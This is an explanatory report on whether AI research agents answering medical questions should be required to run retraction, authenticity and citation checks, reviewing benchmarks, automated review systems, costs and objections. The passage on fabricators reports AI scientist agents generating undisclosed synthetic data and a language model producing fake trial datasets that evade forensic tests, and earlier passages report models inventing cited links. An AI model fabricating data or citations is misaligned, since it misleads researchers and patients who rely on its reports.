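Rao and colleagues tested ten models and agents on one benchmark and found that they invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. Medicine was among the worst fields in a second test, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links failed to open, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links. Some of the failed links were to real pages that had since disappeared. Automatic link checking fixes most of these problems.

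A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models from the leading companies, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors, which the study didn't test.

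The scoring may be too harsh. When several sentences came before a citation, the software treated the citation as meant to support all of them, and it counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. These rules could lower every score, but they don't obviously explain the steep fall for GPT-5.4.

The likely cause is that a model confuses its sources when it writes from many at once. Step 4 of the workflow is meant to prevent this. The agent copies each figure into a table, with the passage it came from, while only that paper is in its context. It then writes from the table. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring how many of a report's claims are linked to a source passage, whether that passage supports the claim, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort a reader needs to check it. A report could score well on all four measures and still rely on trial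 D, so traceable claims make the other checks easier but don't replace them.

### Published designs

Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026), in *Evidence-based AI*, propose a similar division of labour for toxicology and drug regulation. Their "Evidence-based Agent Stack" has nine agents, whose roles range from writing the protocol to turning the evidence into a recommendation. Each agent must produce a record that people can inspect before the next one starts. The data-extraction agent writes "not reported" for missing values, and at least 95% of the extracted numbers must link to an exact passage. Unresolved conflicts go to a person.

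None of the nine agents has the job of checking for retractions or judging whether a study is authentic. The design is also only a proposal, with no test results.

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes working software with ten stages. Claude models screen papers and extract data, while ordinary statistical software does the pooling. The software copies results directly from the statistical output into the manuscript, so the language model can't change them. People must make five decisions, including the eligibility rules and the GRADE ratings. Lin and Yeh's table of stages has no retraction check, and they report no validation.

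They discuss how errors build up across stages: if each of ten stages were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, about 60% of runs would be free of error. They consider this estimate too pessimistic, because people correct some mistakes and the statistical stages don't depend on a language model. But an early mistake can be permanent, since no later stage recovers a trial that the agent wrongly excluded.

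In *PARIS*, each agent saves its work as a file, and a coordinating agent checks the file before starting the next step. People make decisions at three checkpoints. When the developers audited two complete runs, they found that the number of studies drifted as the work passed between agents. They also found that some decisions at the human checkpoints were unrecorded or delegated by the researcher. A human checkpoint is of little use if the person doesn't make the decision, so the log should record who decided and why.

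### Tests of whole reviews

The strongest results come from otto-SR, described in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. In screening, it found 96.7% of the eligible papers, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and it extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7%. Its developers then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. Two results became statistically significant and one lost significance.

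Two people checked every discrepancy in that last test, so the new results came from the system and its human reviewers together. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both now old models, and its developers had not released it to the public as of 2026. Finding more studies is a clear advantage, but it also gives false trials more chances to get in, so the entry check matters more.

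In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) ran five medical reviews from search to draft using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They could compare 13 pooled results with published meta-analyses, and all 13 pointed in the same direction as the published results. For a group of large heart failure trials, the estimates were within 1% of the published ones.

Their extraction experiment is especially relevant to step 4. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper only once, it got one result backwards. It gave an odds ratio of 0.88 for biliary problems after gallbladder surgery when the correct figure was 2.15, making a harm look like a benefit. With three readings and a second model to settle disagreements, none of the 13 results was reversed. The extra readings roughly tripled the cost of extraction.

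In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked their system whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by humans. The system included five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't download the other. It also added three studies, one of them off topic.

The system's pooled effect was 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the published one was 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the difference is within 0.20, a tolerance earlier researchers had used. But that tolerance is larger than either effect. Readers would conclude from the automated review that language models are more persuasive than people, but from the published one that there is hardly any difference.

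Like the other comparisons with published reviews, these tests can't show whether a system would spot a fabricated trial. A better test would add such trials to the literature on questions with known answers, as Zhu and colleagues did with planted documents, and measure how far they moved each system's pooled result.

### What RAISE and the joint statement ask for

The main guidance on using AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which has recommendations for reviewers, developers, publishers and others. In a joint statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), Cochrane and its three partner organisations support the aims of RAISE and explain what they expect of their own authors.

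Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and a person must oversee it. They should plan its use in the protocol and must declare any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement. Examples include choosing studies, extracting data, assessing risk of bias and rating certainty under GRADE. These tasks cover most of the language model's work in the nine-step workflow. A rating of "some concerns" in trustworthiness screening is also a judgement, though the examples don't include such screening.

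For each tool, authors should report its name, version, date of use and known limitations, what they used it for, and why they consider it sound. An agent could produce most of this from its log.

The statement also describes how AI could make rapid reviews safer. In these reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An AI system could act as a second reviewer.

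The four organisations want developers to publish how their tools work, full test results, and the tools' strengths and weaknesses. Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* repeats this request, but neither document binds a company whose agent answers medical questions for the public. Developers of review tools often don't provide such evidence, judging by the full title of *Large language models for systematic reviews* (June 2026), which describes verifiable safeguards as rare.

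### What it would cost

Huang and Lin logged every call to a model in their five reviews. Each review cost between $19.51 and $29.04 at March 2026 prices, with a median of $22.65, and took roughly 5 to 11 hours. Screening titles and abstracts and extracting data accounted for most of the total, and all the other work, including bias assessment and GRADE, accounted for only 4% to 22%.

As a rough estimate, adding the remaining checks to a review of about ten trials might bring the cost to between $30 and $50. Lin and Yeh project that assessing bias in 5 to 10 studies costs $2 to $4, which is a guide to the price of a second run. Nobody has published a cost for all 21 trustworthiness checks, but if the close reading they require costs as much as extracting the trials' data, Lin and Yeh's projections imply another $8 to $18. Retraction lookups cost almost nothing.

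People's time would cost much more. If an agent flagged trials as often as the assessors in the 95-trial exercise did, it would flag about three in every ten. Checking those three would take one person a little over two hours, at the 45 minutes per trial that INSPECT-SR's testers typically took, or two people working independently over four hours in total. That would still cost far less than a conventional review, for which *PARIS* cites an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs. Huang and Lin warn against comparing such figures directly with their $22.65, which leaves out the time researchers spend defining the question, checking the output and interpreting it.

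Most questions don't need a new review. Screening thousands of abstracts took 74% to 86% of the budget in three of Huang and Lin's five reviews. An agent that starts from a good published meta-analysis can skip most of this screening, check the meta-analysis's trials and search only for newer ones. Extracting the data from 11 heart failure trials cost Huang and Lin $2.92, so checking the trials behind a typical answer might cost a few dollars.

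## What speaks for and against requiring these standards of AI agents?

Developers can build these checks into their agents voluntarily. The argument for making them do so has four premises:

1. Many people rely on agents' answers, and a flaw in one agent can affect all its users.
2. False studies sometimes change the conclusions that agents repeat.
3. Some checks catch some of these studies cheaply and with few false alarms.
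4. Without a requirement, many developers will leave the checks out.

The second premise has the most evidence. Removing retracted trials changed statistical significance in about one in six of the affected meta-analyses in VITALITY, and retracted findings are slow to disappear from the literature. Few authors corrected affected publications even after Avenell's team emailed them. According to *Beyond retractions*, citations of a retracted paper fall by only 6.9% a year, and at least half of the later citations still accept its claims.

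The first premise depends on scale. Suppose one company's agent gives 100,000 answers a month that each repeat a published meta-analysis, and 1 in 100 of those meta-analyses includes a retracted trial. At VITALITY's rate, about 160 answers a month would contain a result whose significance changes when the retracted trial is removed. Researchers also use agents. Marshall (2026), in *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research*, describes the Virtual Biotech, a cluster of up to 37,000 agents. It can review published trials and has identified a promising treatment for lung cancer. A fabricated trial could distort such a system's findings before anyone had read the trial.

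The third premise is true of retraction lookups and link checks, which take almost no effort and are rarely wrong. It is doubtful for full trustworthiness screening, because nobody knows how often that screening misses false trials or flags genuine ones.

The fourth is plausible because users can't easily see that a check is missing. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a well-cited report can still reach a misleading conclusion. But some developers add checks without being required to. Scopus AI, for instance, already removes retracted papers before they reach its model.

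So the argument supports requiring the checks that take little effort more strongly than the laborious ones, and most of the objections are to the laborious ones.

### Human reviews were contaminated too

The 847 reviews in VITALITY that pooled retracted trials were systematic reviews, the kind agents would have to imitate. If experts using these standards still included such trials, the standards probably would not prevent an agent from doing the same.

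The best reply is that most of those experts probably never checked whether the trials were authentic. Cochrane's policy on problematic studies dates only from 2021, and INSPECT-SR from 2025. In more than a third of these reviews, reviewers could also have caught a retracted trial with a simple lookup. The contamination shows that the standards were incomplete and that reviewers applied them unevenly.

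A requirement would therefore have to name the checks for retraction and authenticity. A developer told only to "follow systematic review standards" could comply by adding RoB 2 and GRADE, and in the worked examples both sometimes favoured the fabricated trial.

A related complaint is that this would hold agents to a higher standard than doctors, who often read an abstract and move on. The higher standard is somewhat justified, because everyone who uses the same agent may get the same mistake, while doctors' mistakes vary. Specialists who had heard the rumours about Fujii, for example, quietly ignored his trials. An agent can also check the latest retraction notices each time it answers, which a busy doctor can't.

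### Everyday questions don't need full screening

Somebody who asks whether ginger helps with travel sickness doesn't need 21 checks on every trial. A simple calculation shows roughly when a check is worth running. If it costs *c* and has a probability *p* of correcting a wrong answer, it pays for itself when the harm from the wrong answer, *H*, satisfies

$$H > \frac{c}{p}$$

Under the assumptions above, a retraction lookup would change the significance of about 1 answer in 625. If the lookup costs one cent, it is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would do more than about $6 of harm. If trustworthiness screening costs $5 and corrects 1 answer in 100, that threshold rises to $500. If a person also spends two hours on the flagged trials at $50 an hour, it rises to $10,500. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the harm from false alarms, but the thresholds differ so much that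 one rule for every question would make little sense.

Several groups already accept scaling of this kind. The joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues asks reviewers to consider who will use a review and how much risk of error they can tolerate. *GUEST* (2026), a set of preliminary guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, allows researchers to call a study systematic if they control the quality of whichever review steps they use. Large-scale use is also becoming affordable. *Kurate* (2026) describes software that combines fixed checks with language-model agents to appraise papers, and its developers demonstrate it on 4,347 medical and pharmacological papers. This is good evidence that the software can process many papers, but not that it appraises them accurately.

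An agent often can't tell how much is at stake in a question. "Does ivermectin work for COVID-19?" could come from a curious reader or from someone about to take it. It would be safer to set the level of checking by subject, so that any question about whether a treatment works gets more than the minimum, and to let users ask for more.

### Evidence outside randomised trials

RoB 2 and INSPECT-SR are for randomised trials, but people also ask agents about diet, schools and software. Some of the checks transfer to other fields better than others. The entries below are estimates.

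| Check | Observational health studies | Social science | Machine-learning preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction lookup | Useful | Useful for journal articles | Nearly uninformative |
| Registration | Missing from many honest studies | Mostly limited to newer experiments | Rare |
| Impossible numbers | Weak, because samples are often large | Good for small studies with whole-number scores | Possible for accuracy scores |
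| Risk of bias | ROBINS-I | RoB 2 for experiments, other tools for the rest | Reviewers adapt or write their own |
| Repeating the analysis | Possible with public data | Possible if researchers share data | Possible if researchers share code |

In observational studies, researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. The main tool for assessing non-randomised studies of treatments is ROBINS-I, in which assessors compare the study with the randomised trial that would ideally have answered the same question. They look mainly for confounding. For example, if people who take a vitamin also exercise more, researchers may attribute the benefits of exercise to the vitamin. The assessor must work out which such differences matter and whether the researchers measured and adjusted for them, which takes more knowledge of the subject than finding a sentence about sealed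 envelopes. An agent that is good at RoB 2 may therefore be poor at ROBINS-I.

Trustworthiness screening can also miss an increasingly common kind of bad observational study that uses only real data. NHANES is a free US database of health and nutrition surveys. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Spick, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October. Many ignored other causes, did not correct for multiple tests, or used only some of the available years without a clear reason.

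Suppose researchers test 200 factors that have nothing to do with a disease. About ten will reach statistical significance by chance, and publishing only those produces ten false papers with genuine data and correct arithmetic. The GRADE Working Group (2026) warns in a blog post that formulaic papers like these dilute genuine findings, and that AI models trained on them will pass on the errors. GRADE gives some protection because it starts non-randomised evidence at low certainty. Since the survey data are public, an agent could go further by repeating the analysis with all the survey years and adjusting for the obvious confounders.

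In social science, the arithmetic checks should work well, because GRIM and statcheck were both first tested on psychology papers. Registration is less helpful, because many honest older experiments were never registered. Interviews and case studies may contain no numbers to test, and an agent would have to say that it had not checked whether they were authentic.

An AI agent that finds no retraction notice on a machine-learning preprint learns almost nothing about whether the preprint is reliable. Preprints have no journal editor to investigate them. Retraction rates also depend on the field. Mo and colleagues report high rates among top-cited scientists in some clinical specialties, but rates near zero in physics and mathematics.

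In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer (2025) propose restricting research agents to approved lists of peer-reviewed sources. This would exclude much unreliable material, but also much current AI research. It would still admit Fujii's fabricated trials, which were published in peer-reviewed journals.

GRADE can be adapted to AI research. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to route tasks between AI models, starts its comparisons of methods at low certainty because the researchers behind each method chose their own baselines. Every comparison ended up at low or very low. Those ratings may well be fair, but they can't do much to separate better studies from worse ones. An agent would often learn more by rerunning the code. Even without code, it could check whether a reported score is possible. On a benchmark of 198 questions, a single run can't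 have an accuracy of 71.4%, because 141 correct answers make 71.2% and 142 make 71.7%.

The objection is right about INSPECT-SR and RoB 2 as written, but it doesn't undermine the general requirement to check for notices, look for contradictions and state what remains unchecked.

### Automated suspicion can wrong honest authors

In July 2026, Lacsina reported in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* on a screening tool that looks for signs linked to paper mills. If even a tenth of its flags were mistaken, 25,000 papers by honest teams would be under suspicion. An agent could repeat that suspicion to anyone who asked about those papers, and their authors might never find out.

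Agents that follow these standards may also wrongly flag more trials from some countries than from others. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 trials are fraudulent in both a richer and a poorer country. In the richer country, 20% of genuine trials lack prospective registration. In the poorer one 60% do, because fewer hospitals have staff to handle the paperwork. An agent that treats missing registration as a warning would flag 190 genuine trials per 1,000 trials in the richer country and 570 in the poorer one. It would also flag genuine trials from before registration became routine.

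Mo and colleagues also point out that the software, computing power and expertise that screening requires are unevenly distributed, so reviewers and journals in poorer countries may be less able to run the checks or answer an accusation. They propose making screening capacity a shared public resource. Some rankings of research integrity already heavily penalise institutions in certain countries, and an agent that used them would pass the penalty on to individual researchers who had done nothing wrong.

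Signs of AI writing are another unreliable clue. *Disclosure is not documentation* (2026) cites studies in which detectors missed AI-rewritten text and classified scientists' own writing as machine-made. An agent that took polished prose as evidence of an invented trial would be especially likely to wrongly suspect researchers who use AI to improve their English.

A partial answer is to have agents report checkable facts rather than accusations. Mo and colleagues want published error rates, an explanation with each output, and a human decision before any study is excluded. Developers could also let authors submit a correction or explanation, which the agent would show beside the concern.

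These measures would reduce the harm but not remove it, because readers may distrust a trial after seeing any warning. But without screening, false studies can also harm patients in poorer countries, as Peru's advice on ivermectin showed. The objection is still a good reason to leave country and institution out of the screening and to give missing registration little weight by itself. It doesn't apply to retraction notices if the agent has matched the notice to the right paper.

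### Fabricators can use AI too

Pesquisa FAPESP reported that in November 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that GPT-4, with a data-analysis tool, could invent a clinical-trial dataset. According to AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), the data compared two surgical procedures and wrongly indicated that one was better.

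A forensic examination exposed the fake dataset. Many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, and measurements from before surgery were unrelated to those from afterwards. In the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, the researcher Matthias Wjst argued that credible data were much harder to produce than news reports had suggested.

Wjst then joined members of the original group for a second attempt. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran forensic tests on them. They then used the results to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which produced 12 more datasets.

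| | First 12 datasets | 12 refined datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fabrication, out of 304 tests | 103 (33.9%) | 14 (4.6%) |
| Datasets that passed as authentic | Not reported | 4 |

If each test wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, real datasets would produce about 15 flags in 304 tests, so the refined datasets may have looked roughly as clean as real ones overall. The model had instructions to beat these kinds of test, and a new kind might have caught more of the refined datasets. But the team made the data in November 2024, and a forger today would have better models.

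Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) had three language models generate datasets from summary statistics on hip-fracture patients, for the legitimate purpose of creating practice data. The averages differed from their targets by only 0.027 standard deviations in one dataset, but by 0.164 in another. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026) tested images made with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Twenty-four experts correctly told forgeries from real images 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Given one forged image and one real one, the best commercial detector would rate the forgery as more suspicious about 79% of the time.

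AI can also help a forger after publication. *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes long rebuttals to fraud allegations that were written almost entirely by AI. Such rebuttals weaken the usual first step of asking the authors to explain.

AI agents may fabricate some data even without a dishonest researcher. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarises a test of AI scientist agents on 33 tasks that they could complete only through misconduct. Removing explicit pressure to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the agents still generated synthetic data.

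A public requirement could make things worse by showing forgers which checks their work must pass. Whoever invented trial D, the fabricated trial in the first worked example, could run the draft through an agent and fix each problem it found until it found no more. Keeping the checks secret would prevent this, but then nobody could assess their error rates or challenge a false alarm.

*Scientific slop* (2026) concludes that governance can't rely mainly on detecting fakes after the event, because plausible data are easy to make and slow to verify. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. Both points are persuasive for future trials but less so for trials already published, since Fujii and Boldt had no language models and much of the evidence agents read predates such tools.

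For new trials, the checks most likely to keep working are those that compare a paper with records its author didn't create. A model can write a convincing spreadsheet of 4,000 patients, but it can't easily make a hospital's admission figures match it. Under the proposal to rely on individual participant data, reviewers would therefore need data with a traceable history, such as dated files from the hospital's own systems, because a spreadsheet sent by email is now weak evidence that the patients existed.

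### A systematic review can lend authority to poor evidence

A report with a protocol, a flow chart and GRADE ratings looks trustworthy even if its conclusions are wrong. The New Republic warns that careless use of AI in reviews could give poor work "an illusion of scientific credibility" and further weaken confidence in vaccine recommendations.

That is a prediction, and the article doesn't identify any AI-made review that misled people about vaccines. When its writer asked the research tool Elicit whether vaccines cause autism, Elicit reported that studies had consistently found no association, and rephrasing the question several times didn't change the answer. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already said that the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" was "not supported by science".

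The documented cases concern references. Futurism's *Sloppy Work* describes a report on the vaccine preservative thimerosal, posted on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, that cited a 2008 study that doesn't exist. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report also cited missing papers, and PolitiFact found that these citations were correctly formatted, with reputable journals and realistic DOIs. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told PolitiFact that such references are a hallmark of AI. Neither case proves that officials used AI, and neither document was a systematic review.

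Fake references are still rare in journals. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that an audit found 4,046 among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000, though the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025.

Misleading work can also gain authority without AI or fake references. *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* describes an 82-page, self-published paper that claimed a significant link between vaccines and autism. The group behind it included Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 study started the modern scare about such a link. King's College London's *Researchers recommend how to tackle vaccine misinformation* describes how an unpublished analysis linking vaccines to chronic illness spread from a US Senate website to a documentary and then to social media. The first document's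 length and the second's official web address made them look credible.

An agent could make misleading systematic reviews much easier to produce. Someone who wanted to show that a vaccine was harmful could write eligibility rules that excluded the largest studies, and the agent could then carry out every later step correctly. Formal ratings would make the result more convincing.

The usual remedy is for the agent to publish the protocol and list every excluded study with a reason, so that critics can see that the large studies are missing. *Search Shapes Conclusions* describes a method for estimating whether the studies an agent read lean further in one direction than the whole pool of candidates. In runs of one public agent, the method produced an estimate 60% closer to the pool's average than averaging the studies the agent had read. It can't correct for studies that the search never found,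 or for a pool that someone has already narrowed.

Few readers will open a list of exclusions, so what a report is called also matters. A requirement could bar an agent from calling its report a systematic review unless it had completed the steps, and could make it name any missing check near the conclusion. This objection is therefore a reason to make agents disclose what they left out, and a reason against giving them a seal of approval. The cases also support requiring a link or DOI check, which takes little effort and would probably have exposed the missing papers before publication.

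### Who wants what, and who could require it

People who want better evidence disagree about who should be responsible for it. Cochrane and its partners hold a review's human authors responsible. This works well when there are authors, but when a patient asks a commercial agent about a drug, the answer has no human author to hold responsible.

Wong and colleagues, writing as clinicians, accept agents as assistants but not as "pseudoexperts". They fear that trainees who always receive a finished synthesis will never learn to appraise a study themselves. This counts against a requirement, because an agent that rated every trial would leave trainees even less to practise. Wong and colleagues want developers to log an agent's searches and show which sources most influenced each claim, and clinicians to check the most important statements against the original papers, which patients can't be expected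 to do.

Researchers such as Lawrence's team want to inspect raw data rather than rely on a paper's own account. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) makes a similar case in materials science, where experts correctly identified real and AI-generated microscope images only 40% to 51% of the time. An agent usually has no access to raw data, so under this standard it could seldom do more than call the evidence unverified.

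*Large language models for systematic reviews* calls for clearer reporting and stronger safeguards before researchers routinely rely on these models. Marshall reports that there is still no consensus on how to use AI in medical research, or when not to.

Five groups have some power to impose the checks:

- **Developers** can do it fastest, because they control what the agent does before it answers. Some already filter out retracted papers, but a company can drop a voluntary feature at any time.
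- **Benchmark designers** can influence developers who compete for high scores. The retraction score from *Dead Science Walking* is one option, and it is most informative on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.
- **Journals** can set conditions for the reviews they publish. They have done this for other kinds of paper. According to 康, the publisher Frontiers now asks for new experimental validation or extra data from authors whose papers rely only on public databases, and it rejected more than 12,000 simple database studies in a year.
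- **Guideline bodies** can refuse to use a review, whoever or whatever wrote it, unless somebody has checked its trials. Mo and colleagues also want them to revise their advice when serious doubts emerge about a review they used.
- **Regulators** could make the checks a condition of selling an agent for medical decisions. They would have to decide whether that covers a general-purpose agent that millions of people happen to ask about their health.

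An agent working on a Cochrane review already has to meet the policy on problematic studies, because the review's authors have to. Neither that policy nor the joint statement binds an agent that answers the public directly, and it is less clear what medical regulators require of such agents.
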